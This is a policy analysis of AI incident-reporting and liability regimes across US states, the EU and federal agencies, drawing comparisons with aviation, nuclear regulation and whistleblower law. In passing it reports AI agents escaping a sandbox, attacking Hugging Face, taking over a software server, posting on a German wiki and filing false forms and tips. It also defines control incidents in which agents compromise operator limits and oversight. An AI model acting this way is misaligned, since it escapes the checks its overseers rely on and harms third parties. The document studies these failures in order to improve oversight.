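Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California has not disclosed how many incident reports it has received under the law, and the number may be zero. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Journalists can't check, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. Cal OES's first annual summary to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, and California's official page for these summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*,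 lists none so far.

The summary may not tell the public much either. It will combine the incidents and leave out developers' names and anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Cal OES will probably give little detail, because so few companies train frontier models that almost any detail could identify one.

Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through a portal on the Cal OES website, which the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could have used. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

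SB 53 also doesn't cover every frontier model. It requires developers to report incidents only for models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and encourages them to report incidents involving smaller ones. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken less computation than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic might not have to report a serious failure by one of those models, even if it killed someone.

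The penalties are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and the state attorney general has to seek it in court. At its late-2025 revenue of about $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in that much in less than half an hour. South Korea's phone carriers also faced fines for not reporting that were small compared with the harm publicity could do them, and all of them reported late or not at all.

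Cal OES may also accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's reporting rules if the federal standards are substantially equivalent or stricter, even if no reports go to the state. A developer that chose the federal route and then broke the federal standard would also break state law, so voluntary federal guidance would become binding on it. But without the reports, California would have trouble noticing a breach.

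California may soon tighten its AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, according to Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In November a state report recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing at every stage of a model's life, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), contrasts this with Trump's reliance on the companies to regulate themselves. California also has reasons to protect the industry, which is based largely in the San Francisco area, but it doesn't depend on these firms for its defense.

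### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act share California's definition of a critical safety incident, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and the reporting period starts earlier.

New York legislators got Governor Kathy Hochul to accept a broader reporting rule for AI developers. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's terms, which require a developer to report only once an incident has definitely taken place. The final version also requires a report if the developer reasonably believes that one has occurred. That wording would rule out the excuse LG Uplus gave in South Korea, that it had not yet confirmed a breach, but neither version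 helps if the developer doesn't look for incidents.

Under the California and Illinois laws, an initial report needs little more than a date, a reason the incident qualifies and a short description. In New York, reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to make rules, so it could demand fuller information. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, New York could also require follow-up reports after an incident. The state will keep reports confidential and publish an anonymized summary each year from 2028.

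Illinois sends each report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, an elected official who doesn't answer to the governor. This makes it harder for one friendly office to suppress a report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An audit could therefore turn up incidents that the developer never reported.

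Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full version until five years after it stops offering the frontier model concerned. The developer chooses the redactions, but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. The Illinois attorney general also gets the redacted version, which weakens the audit as a check because the state has to trust the developer's judgment about what to remove.

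Illinois and New York can each fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets private individuals sue, according to the Illinois text and, for New York, IRMI, a publisher of insurance guides. Enforcement therefore depends on one official in each state. Illinois also requires its emergency agency to name any federal rules that could replace the state's own, but those rules must include independent audits.

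California and Illinois both exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If an AI system caused mass casualties during a lawful military operation, the developer might not have to report them as a catastrophic risk. A death caused by loss of control would still be reportable, but a developer working on a classified system might not be free to tell a state agency about it.

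### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

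A code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines. Developers that sign it agree to make a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed the chapter containing these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign.

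The code is broader than the American state laws because its cybersecurity category includes breaches that hurt nobody. OpenAI told European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, although California did not require it to report the attack. But the Act doesn't cover near-misses, and because it is unclear what counts as serious, OpenAI has been able to decide that some failures, such as the RubyGems one, don't qualify.

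The Act also allows much larger fines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's late-2025 revenue, the largest possible fine would be about $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum.

The AI Office has less reason than Washington to protect American developers, though the Commission does want European firms such as Mistral to succeed. Washington can still pressure it. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The Commission can't cancel the duty to report, but it can choose not to punish a breach. The public would have trouble finding out, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish incident reports and has a confidentiality article that protects trade secrets.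 The Commission would not even give the date of OpenAI's report on the wiki.

### Federal arrangements in Washington

Anthropic's visa applications prompted the Super Intelligence Force to demand immediate incident reports in October 2026. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The Force's leaders also warned companies against late notice, "inadequate corrective action" and "a failure to take responsibility".

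The Force has no authority from Congress, and Stan reports that its first formal meeting, on October 15, did not discuss any new rules. So the only penalty for ignoring the demand is officials' displeasure. That could matter more than a fine to a favored firm, like the developer in the earlier example that had a valuable status to lose. But the threat deters concealment only if officials would punish a firm they need, and they have not yet had to make that decision. The case that prompted the warning came from Anthropic, which the Pentagon was already fighting in court.

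The reporting channel that Emil Michael of the Pentagon is designing should also cover hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Sending these reports to a department that buys the models could be useful, since buyers need to know about defects. But a department whose program depends on a supplier may prefer that problems be fixed quietly, and the supplier may hesitate to report them to a customer that could cancel its contract. A channel run by an agency that has no contracts with the suppliers would avoid both problems.

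The day after the Force's meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance says a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the safeguards that keep it under human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

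This is the best definition in any of the American rules because it covers what developers have been finding. It would include the visa forms, the German wiki, and probably the takeover of OpenAI's software server. It excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions, which leaves ordinary hacking to other rules.

The agencies also recommend that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and find the cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. As the missing logs at KT showed, the logs would help outsiders most, because a later investigator could use them to find a failure that the developer left out of its reports.

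But a developer can ignore all of this without breaking a law. The agencies invite reports of incidents and near-misses, and one agency, the NSA, may want to keep some failures secret. CISA has more experience working with companies hit by cyberattacks, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that it was absent from the new Force. The companies that signed the White House accord also promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline will not have broken a law.

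| Rule | What triggers a report | Who besides the firm might discover it | Who receives it | Who can waive or displace it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident, within 15 days | Members of the public, staff with legal protection | Cal OES | Cal OES, by accepting a federal substitute; Congress | Anonymized yearly summary, due from January 2027 |
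| New York, RAISE Act | Same incidents, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Members of the public | Department of Financial Services | Congress | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois | Same incidents, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Members of the public, staff with legal protection, auditors from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Emergency agency, by accepting a federal substitute; Congress | Redacted audits; anonymized yearly summary by 2029 |
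| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Outside evaluators, staff with legal protection | AI Office | Commission, by not enforcing | No required publication |
| Federal voluntary practices | Control incident or near-miss | Investigators, if the firm keeps the logs | NIST, NSA and CISA | The firm, by not taking part | No required publication |

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills that would change this. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so state reporting duties would survive. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval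 before releasing an advanced model, giving them a reason to answer the regulator's questions. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

Government evaluators would change disclosure the most, because officials would no longer have to wait for a company to report a failure. But the Commerce Department, where those evaluators work, also promotes American business. If its officials want an AI company to win export markets and learn that the company's model has broken into a foreign government's network, they will be tempted to keep the news quiet.

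### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance for the approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

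In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report near-misses. Many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licenses, so the next year the FAA handed the program to the space agency, NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. Its staff remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender, and publish the rest in a searchable database. The FAA generally does not penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

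*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It finds that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer mistakes to an agency that fines them, but an agency that promises never to punish can't hold anyone to account. Companies required by law to report usually do so to a regulator, while voluntary reporting often works better when the agency receiving the reports has no power to punish.

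Wei and Heim found that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad, while an agency that doesn't regulate faces less of this pressure. Regulators of a national champion have even more reason to avoid bad news, because the government has publicly tied itself to the firm's success.

Wei and Heim chose nine industries that already had robust reporting, so their findings can't show that such systems resist state favoritism. The findings are better evidence for using several reporting channels, since eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond independent databases. In pesticides, the sources include farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and state governments. A hospital can report a poisoning even if the manufacturer says nothing. AI agents that break into websites also leave evidence with their victims, and a public body that collected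 victims' reports would depend less on developers for information.

Copying NASA's system would be harder. Its reports come from individual pilots and controllers, not airlines, and NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others. An engineer at one of a handful of AI developers is much easier to identify, especially if only ten people worked on the failed test. NASA also removes the airline's name, which does the public little harm because other airlines' crews can still learn the same lesson. But a bank choosing an AI supplier needs to know whose model failed.

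Of the three agencies that now invite AI reports, NIST is most like NASA because it has little power to punish. But it is part of the Commerce Department, so an anonymous system for reporting near-misses would need a legal promise that NIST would not pass names to officials who award contracts or impose fines.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Critics argued that it went easy on an industry it was trying to build, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed its own inspectors at power plants, traditionally at least two at each site.

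Plant owners must give these resident inspectors an office and let them move around the plant as freely as regular employees, after the usual security and safety checks. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC moves inspectors to another site after several years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. It publishes their safety findings but withholds most details about security.

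Plant owners must also report events themselves, starting with a call to the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on how serious the event is. For many events, they must send a written report within 60 days. They must report conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nothing went wrong. The NRC publishes most of the calls within days and the written reports later, naming the plant. These rules have worked for decades, and owners have kept reporting. However, AI developers, unlike plant owners, do not need a federal license to operate.

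Even so, the inspectors can miss things, and the agency can be too lenient. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, even though resident inspectors had been on site the whole time. Only a thin steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC had wanted similar plants inspected by the end of 2001, but let Davis-Besse run until February. The agency's independent inspector general concluded that the NRC allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses. A resident inspector could not have exposed that leniency alone. In 2006 the owner admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the plant's condition and agreed to pay $28 million.

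The outside assessors now working inside AI companies have less power than nuclear inspectors, which matters if the company comes under pressure. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compares the six METR staff who have employee-like access to resident bank examiners. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

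| | Nuclear resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why they have access | Federal regulation | The company's agreement | The company's agreement |
| What they may examine | The whole plant, like a regular employee | Much of what an employee can see | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Who decides what to withhold from the public | The NRC | Anthropic, for narrow redactions, but it cannot veto a report | OpenAI, for confidential information; it can also request delays |
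| What can happen if the firm resists | Fines, or an order to shut down | METR can protest or leave | The assessors can protest or leave |

The most important difference is who may redact. A company that can remove "confidential information" might remove the date it learned of a failure, though an assessor who objected could say so publicly. Redaction is safer if the company must describe what it removed and why, as Illinois will require. Having an outside referee read the full version and settle disputes would be an even better safeguard.

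Agreements that limit an investigation's scope can hide more than redactions do. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, Mission Local reports, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company responded. The public learned much from their report about what the agents did but little about what managers knew, which is what would reveal a cover-up. Still, METR has published harsh findings about OpenAI's monitoring, so voluntary access can lead to public criticism.

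Assessors also differ from inspectors in their independence from the industry. Few people have the necessary skills. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, had contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES. In 2026 Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification bodies and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws could stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, but they can't quickly increase the number of experienced auditors.

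Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work for the government, but that would not automatically solve the problem either, because the government may favor the company. Britain got around a related difficulty with its center for inspecting Huawei's equipment. Huawei paid for the center, but an oversight board led by officials with no stake in the company's success published the results. The United States could similarly ask a body that answers to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to publish a yearly review of what evaluators found and what agencies did about it.

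### Employees who speak up

Employees discover failures that neither the public nor an auditor would find. SB 53 protects workers whose jobs involve assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group who qualify. The law would not cover an office manager or a salesperson who sees an alarming message. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the authorities, but a company that keeps quiet about a failure often breaks no law.

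Illinois protects covered employees who report to the emergency agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a coworker with power to fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Complaints go to officers and directors at least quarterly, except to anyone accused in them. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, according to the list of sections on the New York State Senate website.

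None of this would have protected the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki. They spoke to journalists, and agents trading tips on a disused website hardly amount to a specific danger of mass casualties. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October might have qualified as covered employees, but the Illinois law, which has yet to take effect, does not protect disclosures to evaluators such as METR. Access is of little use to evaluators if the staff who know where to look risk their jobs by talking to them. Adding approved evaluators to the law's list of protected recipients would be a modest change with a large effect.

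Protected reports also go to the government, so an employee of a favored firm must trust officials who may want the firm to succeed. Under the Illinois list, the employee can at least choose between state and federal authorities. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, go further by protecting some people who go public. They apply if the authorities failed to act in time, or if the person had good reason to think that the public was in imminent danger or that officials might be colluding with the company. The collusion condition closely fits state favoritism. But most employees of American developers work outside Europe, and it isn't clear how far the rules would protect them.

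### What to publish, and when

There are two serious objections to making firms publish their failures. First, if a developer explains how its agents escaped, attackers may use the same flaw. Second, firms will be less candid if the public reads what they write. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew about it is as valuable to someone suing the company as it is to people trying to prevent the next incident. Limits on liability, discussed in the next section, are one answer to the second objection.

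Both objections apply mainly to technical detail and internal analysis. They are much weaker against a short public notice that names the firm, briefly describes the failure, and states when the firm learned of it, who was affected and whether the flaw is fixed. Such a notice from OpenAI about the wiki would have told attackers almost nothing. Lawyers for an injured person would learn that a failure had happened, but it is hard to defend keeping that from the victim. California already requires companies to notify people whose personal data hackers have stolen. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that no similar duty of public disclosure exists for AI.

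Publication can take several forms, and the right one depends on what happened:

- **Delay** suits a flaw that others could still exploit. The Federal Reserve names the banks that take its ordinary emergency loans about two years later, and the Justice Department let AT&T postpone news of a data theft. If the officials granting a delay also favor the firm, they may extend it indefinitely, so each delay should expire on a fixed date unless an independent body renews it.
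- **Anonymous summaries** suit near-misses. They spread the lesson and protect candor, which matters most where outsiders would never find out anyway. They don't help customers compare developers.
- **Two tiers** suit actual safety failures. The firm publishes the short notice and sends the full account to a confidential recipient, much as the NRC publishes safety findings but withholds security details.

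Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that firms send the government a simple notice first and a fuller report after they have dealt with the problem. They also want agencies to warn other companies that have the same vulnerability. They point out that outside experts analyzed the Hugging Face attack quickly because the facts were public. Regulators published banks' stress-test results so that outsiders could analyze them too.

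Public notice gives firms less reason to look for failures, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. Minimum requirements for monitoring and logs would partly offset this effect. Regulators who compare firms should use the delay between discovery and notice, because counting notices would penalize the firms that monitor best.

Officials could still agree to treat a favored firm's failures as near-misses, which would keep its name out of the news. To check for this, the GAO or a state auditor could compare the confidential reports with the public notices each year and publish only the number of reports that should have led to a public notice but did not.

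## Which liability rules still work when the government protects the firm?

A reporting rule works only if the firm reports and officials act on what they read. An injured person can sue even if neither happens, and can use the lawsuit to obtain the firm's records. How well each liability rule works therefore depends on who can bring a claim and whether a government that favors the firm can stop it.

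### Suits over products built for the government

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during training, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the maker, a division of United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch opened outward and water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military supplier does not have to pay for a design defect under state law if three conditions hold:

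- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia explained that the court required a warning because a supplier would otherwise have a reason to hide risks, since revealing them might disrupt the contract and hiding them would bring no liability. The developer in the earlier example, which has a valuable status to lose, presents the same problem.

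But the supplier has to warn only the government. If officials accept the risk and tell nobody, the supplier can still use the defense against the people who were hurt. Some courts have also applied the defense to claims that users weren't warned, provided the government decided what warnings to give. Because the condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about, a firm that never tests its product has nothing to report.

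Few AI developers could rely on this defense today. Scalia gave the example of a government that orders a standard helicopter by model number and so has no particular interest in how its hatch opens. The Pentagon mostly buys models that developers designed themselves and also sell to the public, and nobody writes precise specifications for how such a model will behave in every situation. A developer that built a model to a military customer's detailed requirements, such as rules for identifying targets, would have a stronger claim to the defense.

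The contractor defense can fail even when the Pentagon relies on the supplier. 3M sold the military earplugs that could loosen in the ear, and service members sued over damaged hearing. In 2020 a federal judge in Florida rejected 3M's contractor defense because the military had not specified the design. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $6 billion to settle claims from more than 200,000 people.

The government can also keep evidence out of court by claiming that it would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report. In 2000, the daughter of one victim found the declassified report, which described poor maintenance and, according to the families, contained no secrets. The government can make the same claim in a suit between private parties, so someone hurt by a model on a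 classified network might be unable to prove what went wrong.

### Whistleblowers who sue for the government

The public learned of the defect in 3M's earplugs largely through a qui tam suit, in which a rival earplug maker accused 3M of knowing that the earplugs were too short to fit properly and not telling the military. 3M paid $9.1 million in 2018 to settle without admitting liability, and the rival received about $1.9 million. Service members began suing soon after the Justice Department announced the settlement.

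Whistleblowers bring qui tam suits under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly cheats the government owes three times the loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower gets 15 to 25% of the recovery if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25 to 30% if it doesn't. In fiscal year 2025 the department reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the act and 1,297 whistleblower suits, both records. Most of the money came from health care.

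The False Claims Act can apply to software flaws. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses and misrepresented their security. The government did not have to show that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer could sue the company under the act if it assured the Pentagon that its agents could not leave a sealed environment when it knew they already had.

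The chance that an engineer will report a safety failure for a whistleblower reward makes hiding it riskier, but the reward may be too small to matter at a frontier AI firm. Illumina's whistleblower received about $1.9 million, while senior AI researchers can hold shares worth far more. The False Claims Act also covers only false claims for government money. OpenAI's agents misused a German wiki, but an employee could sue under the act only if the company had lied about this to a federal customer.

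A firm can also weaken a future suit by telling the agency about a problem. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement creates liability only if it was material, meaning it could affect the government's decision to pay. If officials know that a supplier has broken a requirement and pay in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. So if a developer confidentially reports a failure to an agency that depends on it, and the agency keeps paying, the developer's employees will have trouble suing over that failure later.

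The Justice Department can end a qui tam suit against the whistleblower's wishes. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, accused his former employer of helping hospitals overbill Medicare. The department at first left the case to him, but years later it moved to dismiss it because it thought the burden outweighed the likely benefit. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the department can do this whenever it has joined the case, even late, and that judges should refuse only in exceptional circumstances. A department that wanted to protect a favored firm could therefore end a suit by citing its burden, although it would have to do so before a judge.

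A constitutional challenge could end these suits. In September 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Florida ruled that whistleblowers who sue for the government exercise executive power without being properly appointed. The Justice Department has defended the law on appeal, and an appeals court heard arguments in December 2025. Three Supreme Court justices had already written in Polansky's case that the question deserves attention. If the challenge succeeds, only the government could sue its suppliers for defrauding it, including the firms it protects.

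### How nuclear operators share one another's losses

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Each plant must now carry about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute, up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining harm.

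This arrangement gives operators a reason to watch one another, since any of them could have to pay for another's mistake. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site. Its ratings have affected plants' property insurance premiums. The institute shares its findings with operators and the regulator but does not publish them, so shared liability has improved openness mainly within the industry.

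The government also controls part of the compensation. Victims of the most serious nuclear accidents are excused from proving that the operator was careless only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission formally declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." The commission declined to do so for Three Mile Island, though insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

The cap on nuclear operators' liability is a form of state favoritism, because it moves the cost of the worst accidents from operators to victims or taxpayers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the cap was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, which is small compared with the cost of running one.

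A similar pool for AI would have few members. With five developers, each would pay a fifth of any losses that exceeded a rival's insurance, so each would have a strong reason to check the others' safeguards. But they compete far more directly than power plants in different regions do, and a Google inspector would learn a great deal about OpenAI's work. Five firms could also agree to keep a failure quiet more easily than dozens could. The pool would encourage more disclosure if an outside body ran the inspections and published the main findings.

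### What the November advice and December memorandum cover

On November 12, 2026, leaders of the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to be more lenient for at least 12 months toward companies that report cyber incidents. Accounts disagree about whom this was meant to help. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), citing an unnamed official, describes the advice as an attempt to get AI companies to report critical incidents. According to Eastland, officials now think that older standards for punishing companies after cyber incidents discourage them from sharing information. A month earlier, the Force had threatened developers with consequences for late reports.

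*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters article carried by the Express Tribune and based on an administration statement, reports that Emil Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Separately, the group discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fearing legal consequences. As the article describes it, the legal protection under discussion is for the operators that are attacked, not for AI developers.

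*CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, partly explains the difference. According to the summary, the Force presented the idea as help for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, but urged agencies to give flexibility to any company that voluntarily reports vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

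The White House set out the policy in a presidential memorandum dated December 7. Its wording is broad, as paraphrased in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026). Agencies must review their policies so that they can limit the liability of individuals and companies that find a security vulnerability or incident and voluntarily report it to repair or prevent harm. They have 12 months to prepare measures. *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Force's chairman, Jay Clayton, addressed the memorandum's message to owners of critical infrastructure "and other sectors".

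Relief under the memorandum therefore seems to depend on the type of event, not the type of company. If a developer's agents broke into another firm's computers, the developer could report that as a security incident and ask for the same leniency as a hacked hospital. Nothing in the reported wording limits relief to victims. But many safety failures don't involve computer security. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify, and neither would a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. The standards Michael is preparing would have to cover those.

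Agencies could still interpret the memorandum more narrowly, for example by refusing relief to a company whose own system caused the intrusion. The memorandum grants no relief by itself. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies are to examine their rules and propose ways to ease liability, and that companies remain responsible for fixing what they report. The memorandum also covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, so it could apply to failures like many of those in 2026, which fell outside California's narrow definition.

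The president cannot use a memorandum to stop a state or an injured person from suing, but Congress can block such suits by law, as it did for phone carriers in 2008. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, protects companies from suits over sharing threat data with the government and one another. It does not shield them from liability for the underlying harm. The law was due to expire on December 11, and the memorandum is partly a stopgap in case Congress does not renew it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups have asked Congress to extend the law's protections.

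### Does forgiving firms make them more honest?

The argument for reducing a company's liability when it discloses a failure is that its lawyers will otherwise advise it to write down and reveal as little as possible, and regulators will miss information they need to prevent the next failure. The best evidence comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which since 1995 has reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them.

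Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied this policy in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). Companies were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, and if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. So a safe harbor seems to work best alongside a credible threat of enforcement, as Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts.

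Companies may also report only minor failures. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those the agency found itself and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. OpenAI's six minor cases from September 2026 fit this pattern, although it published them without any safe harbor. A large number of reports would therefore not prove that firms had revealed their worst failures.

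The case against relief is that firms may take less care. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failure would cost a developer 1,000 in penalties and compensation, and that a safeguard costing 40 would cut the chance of that failure from 10% to 5%. The safeguard would save 50 on average, so the developer would buy it. If a safe harbor cut the cost of a reported failure by a quarter, the safeguard would save only 37.5, and the developer would not buy it.

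Officials can limit this problem by forgiving penalties but not compensation, so the developer would still have to pay the people it hurt. The EPA also denies relief for repeated violations, violations that caused serious harm, and those that the government or an outsider would have exposed anyway. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Under similar conditions, OpenAI could not have obtained relief for the German wiki by reporting it after journalists had called.

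Favoritism adds another risk, because agencies decide whether a company acted in good faith. If they are more lenient with national champions, relief becomes one more benefit those firms could lose by embarrassing officials. Written criteria and published decisions would reduce that risk. An agency could also grant relief only after a short public notice, so that customers would hear about the failure. No such requirement appears in the accounts of the memorandum.

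### State attorneys general and injured people

State attorneys general, most of them elected, don't answer to the president. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, November 2026). Three months earlier, a state official had testified that the same attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. A state with a narrow reporting law can therefore still sue over a failure under its other laws.

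If the suit survives OpenAI's attempts to dismiss it, the state could demand documents about the weeks before the attack, a period outside the agreed scope of METR's investigation. Those documents might show what managers knew about the agents' behavior in May. But the public might not see them, because courts often let companies keep commercial information confidential, and the two sides could settle first.

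Eight other attorneys general jointly sued OpenAI on October 14 over harm to users. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that Florida had sued separately in June, and that OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on policy. Florida's attorney general is a Republican, like the president, so loyalty to the president has not stopped these cases.

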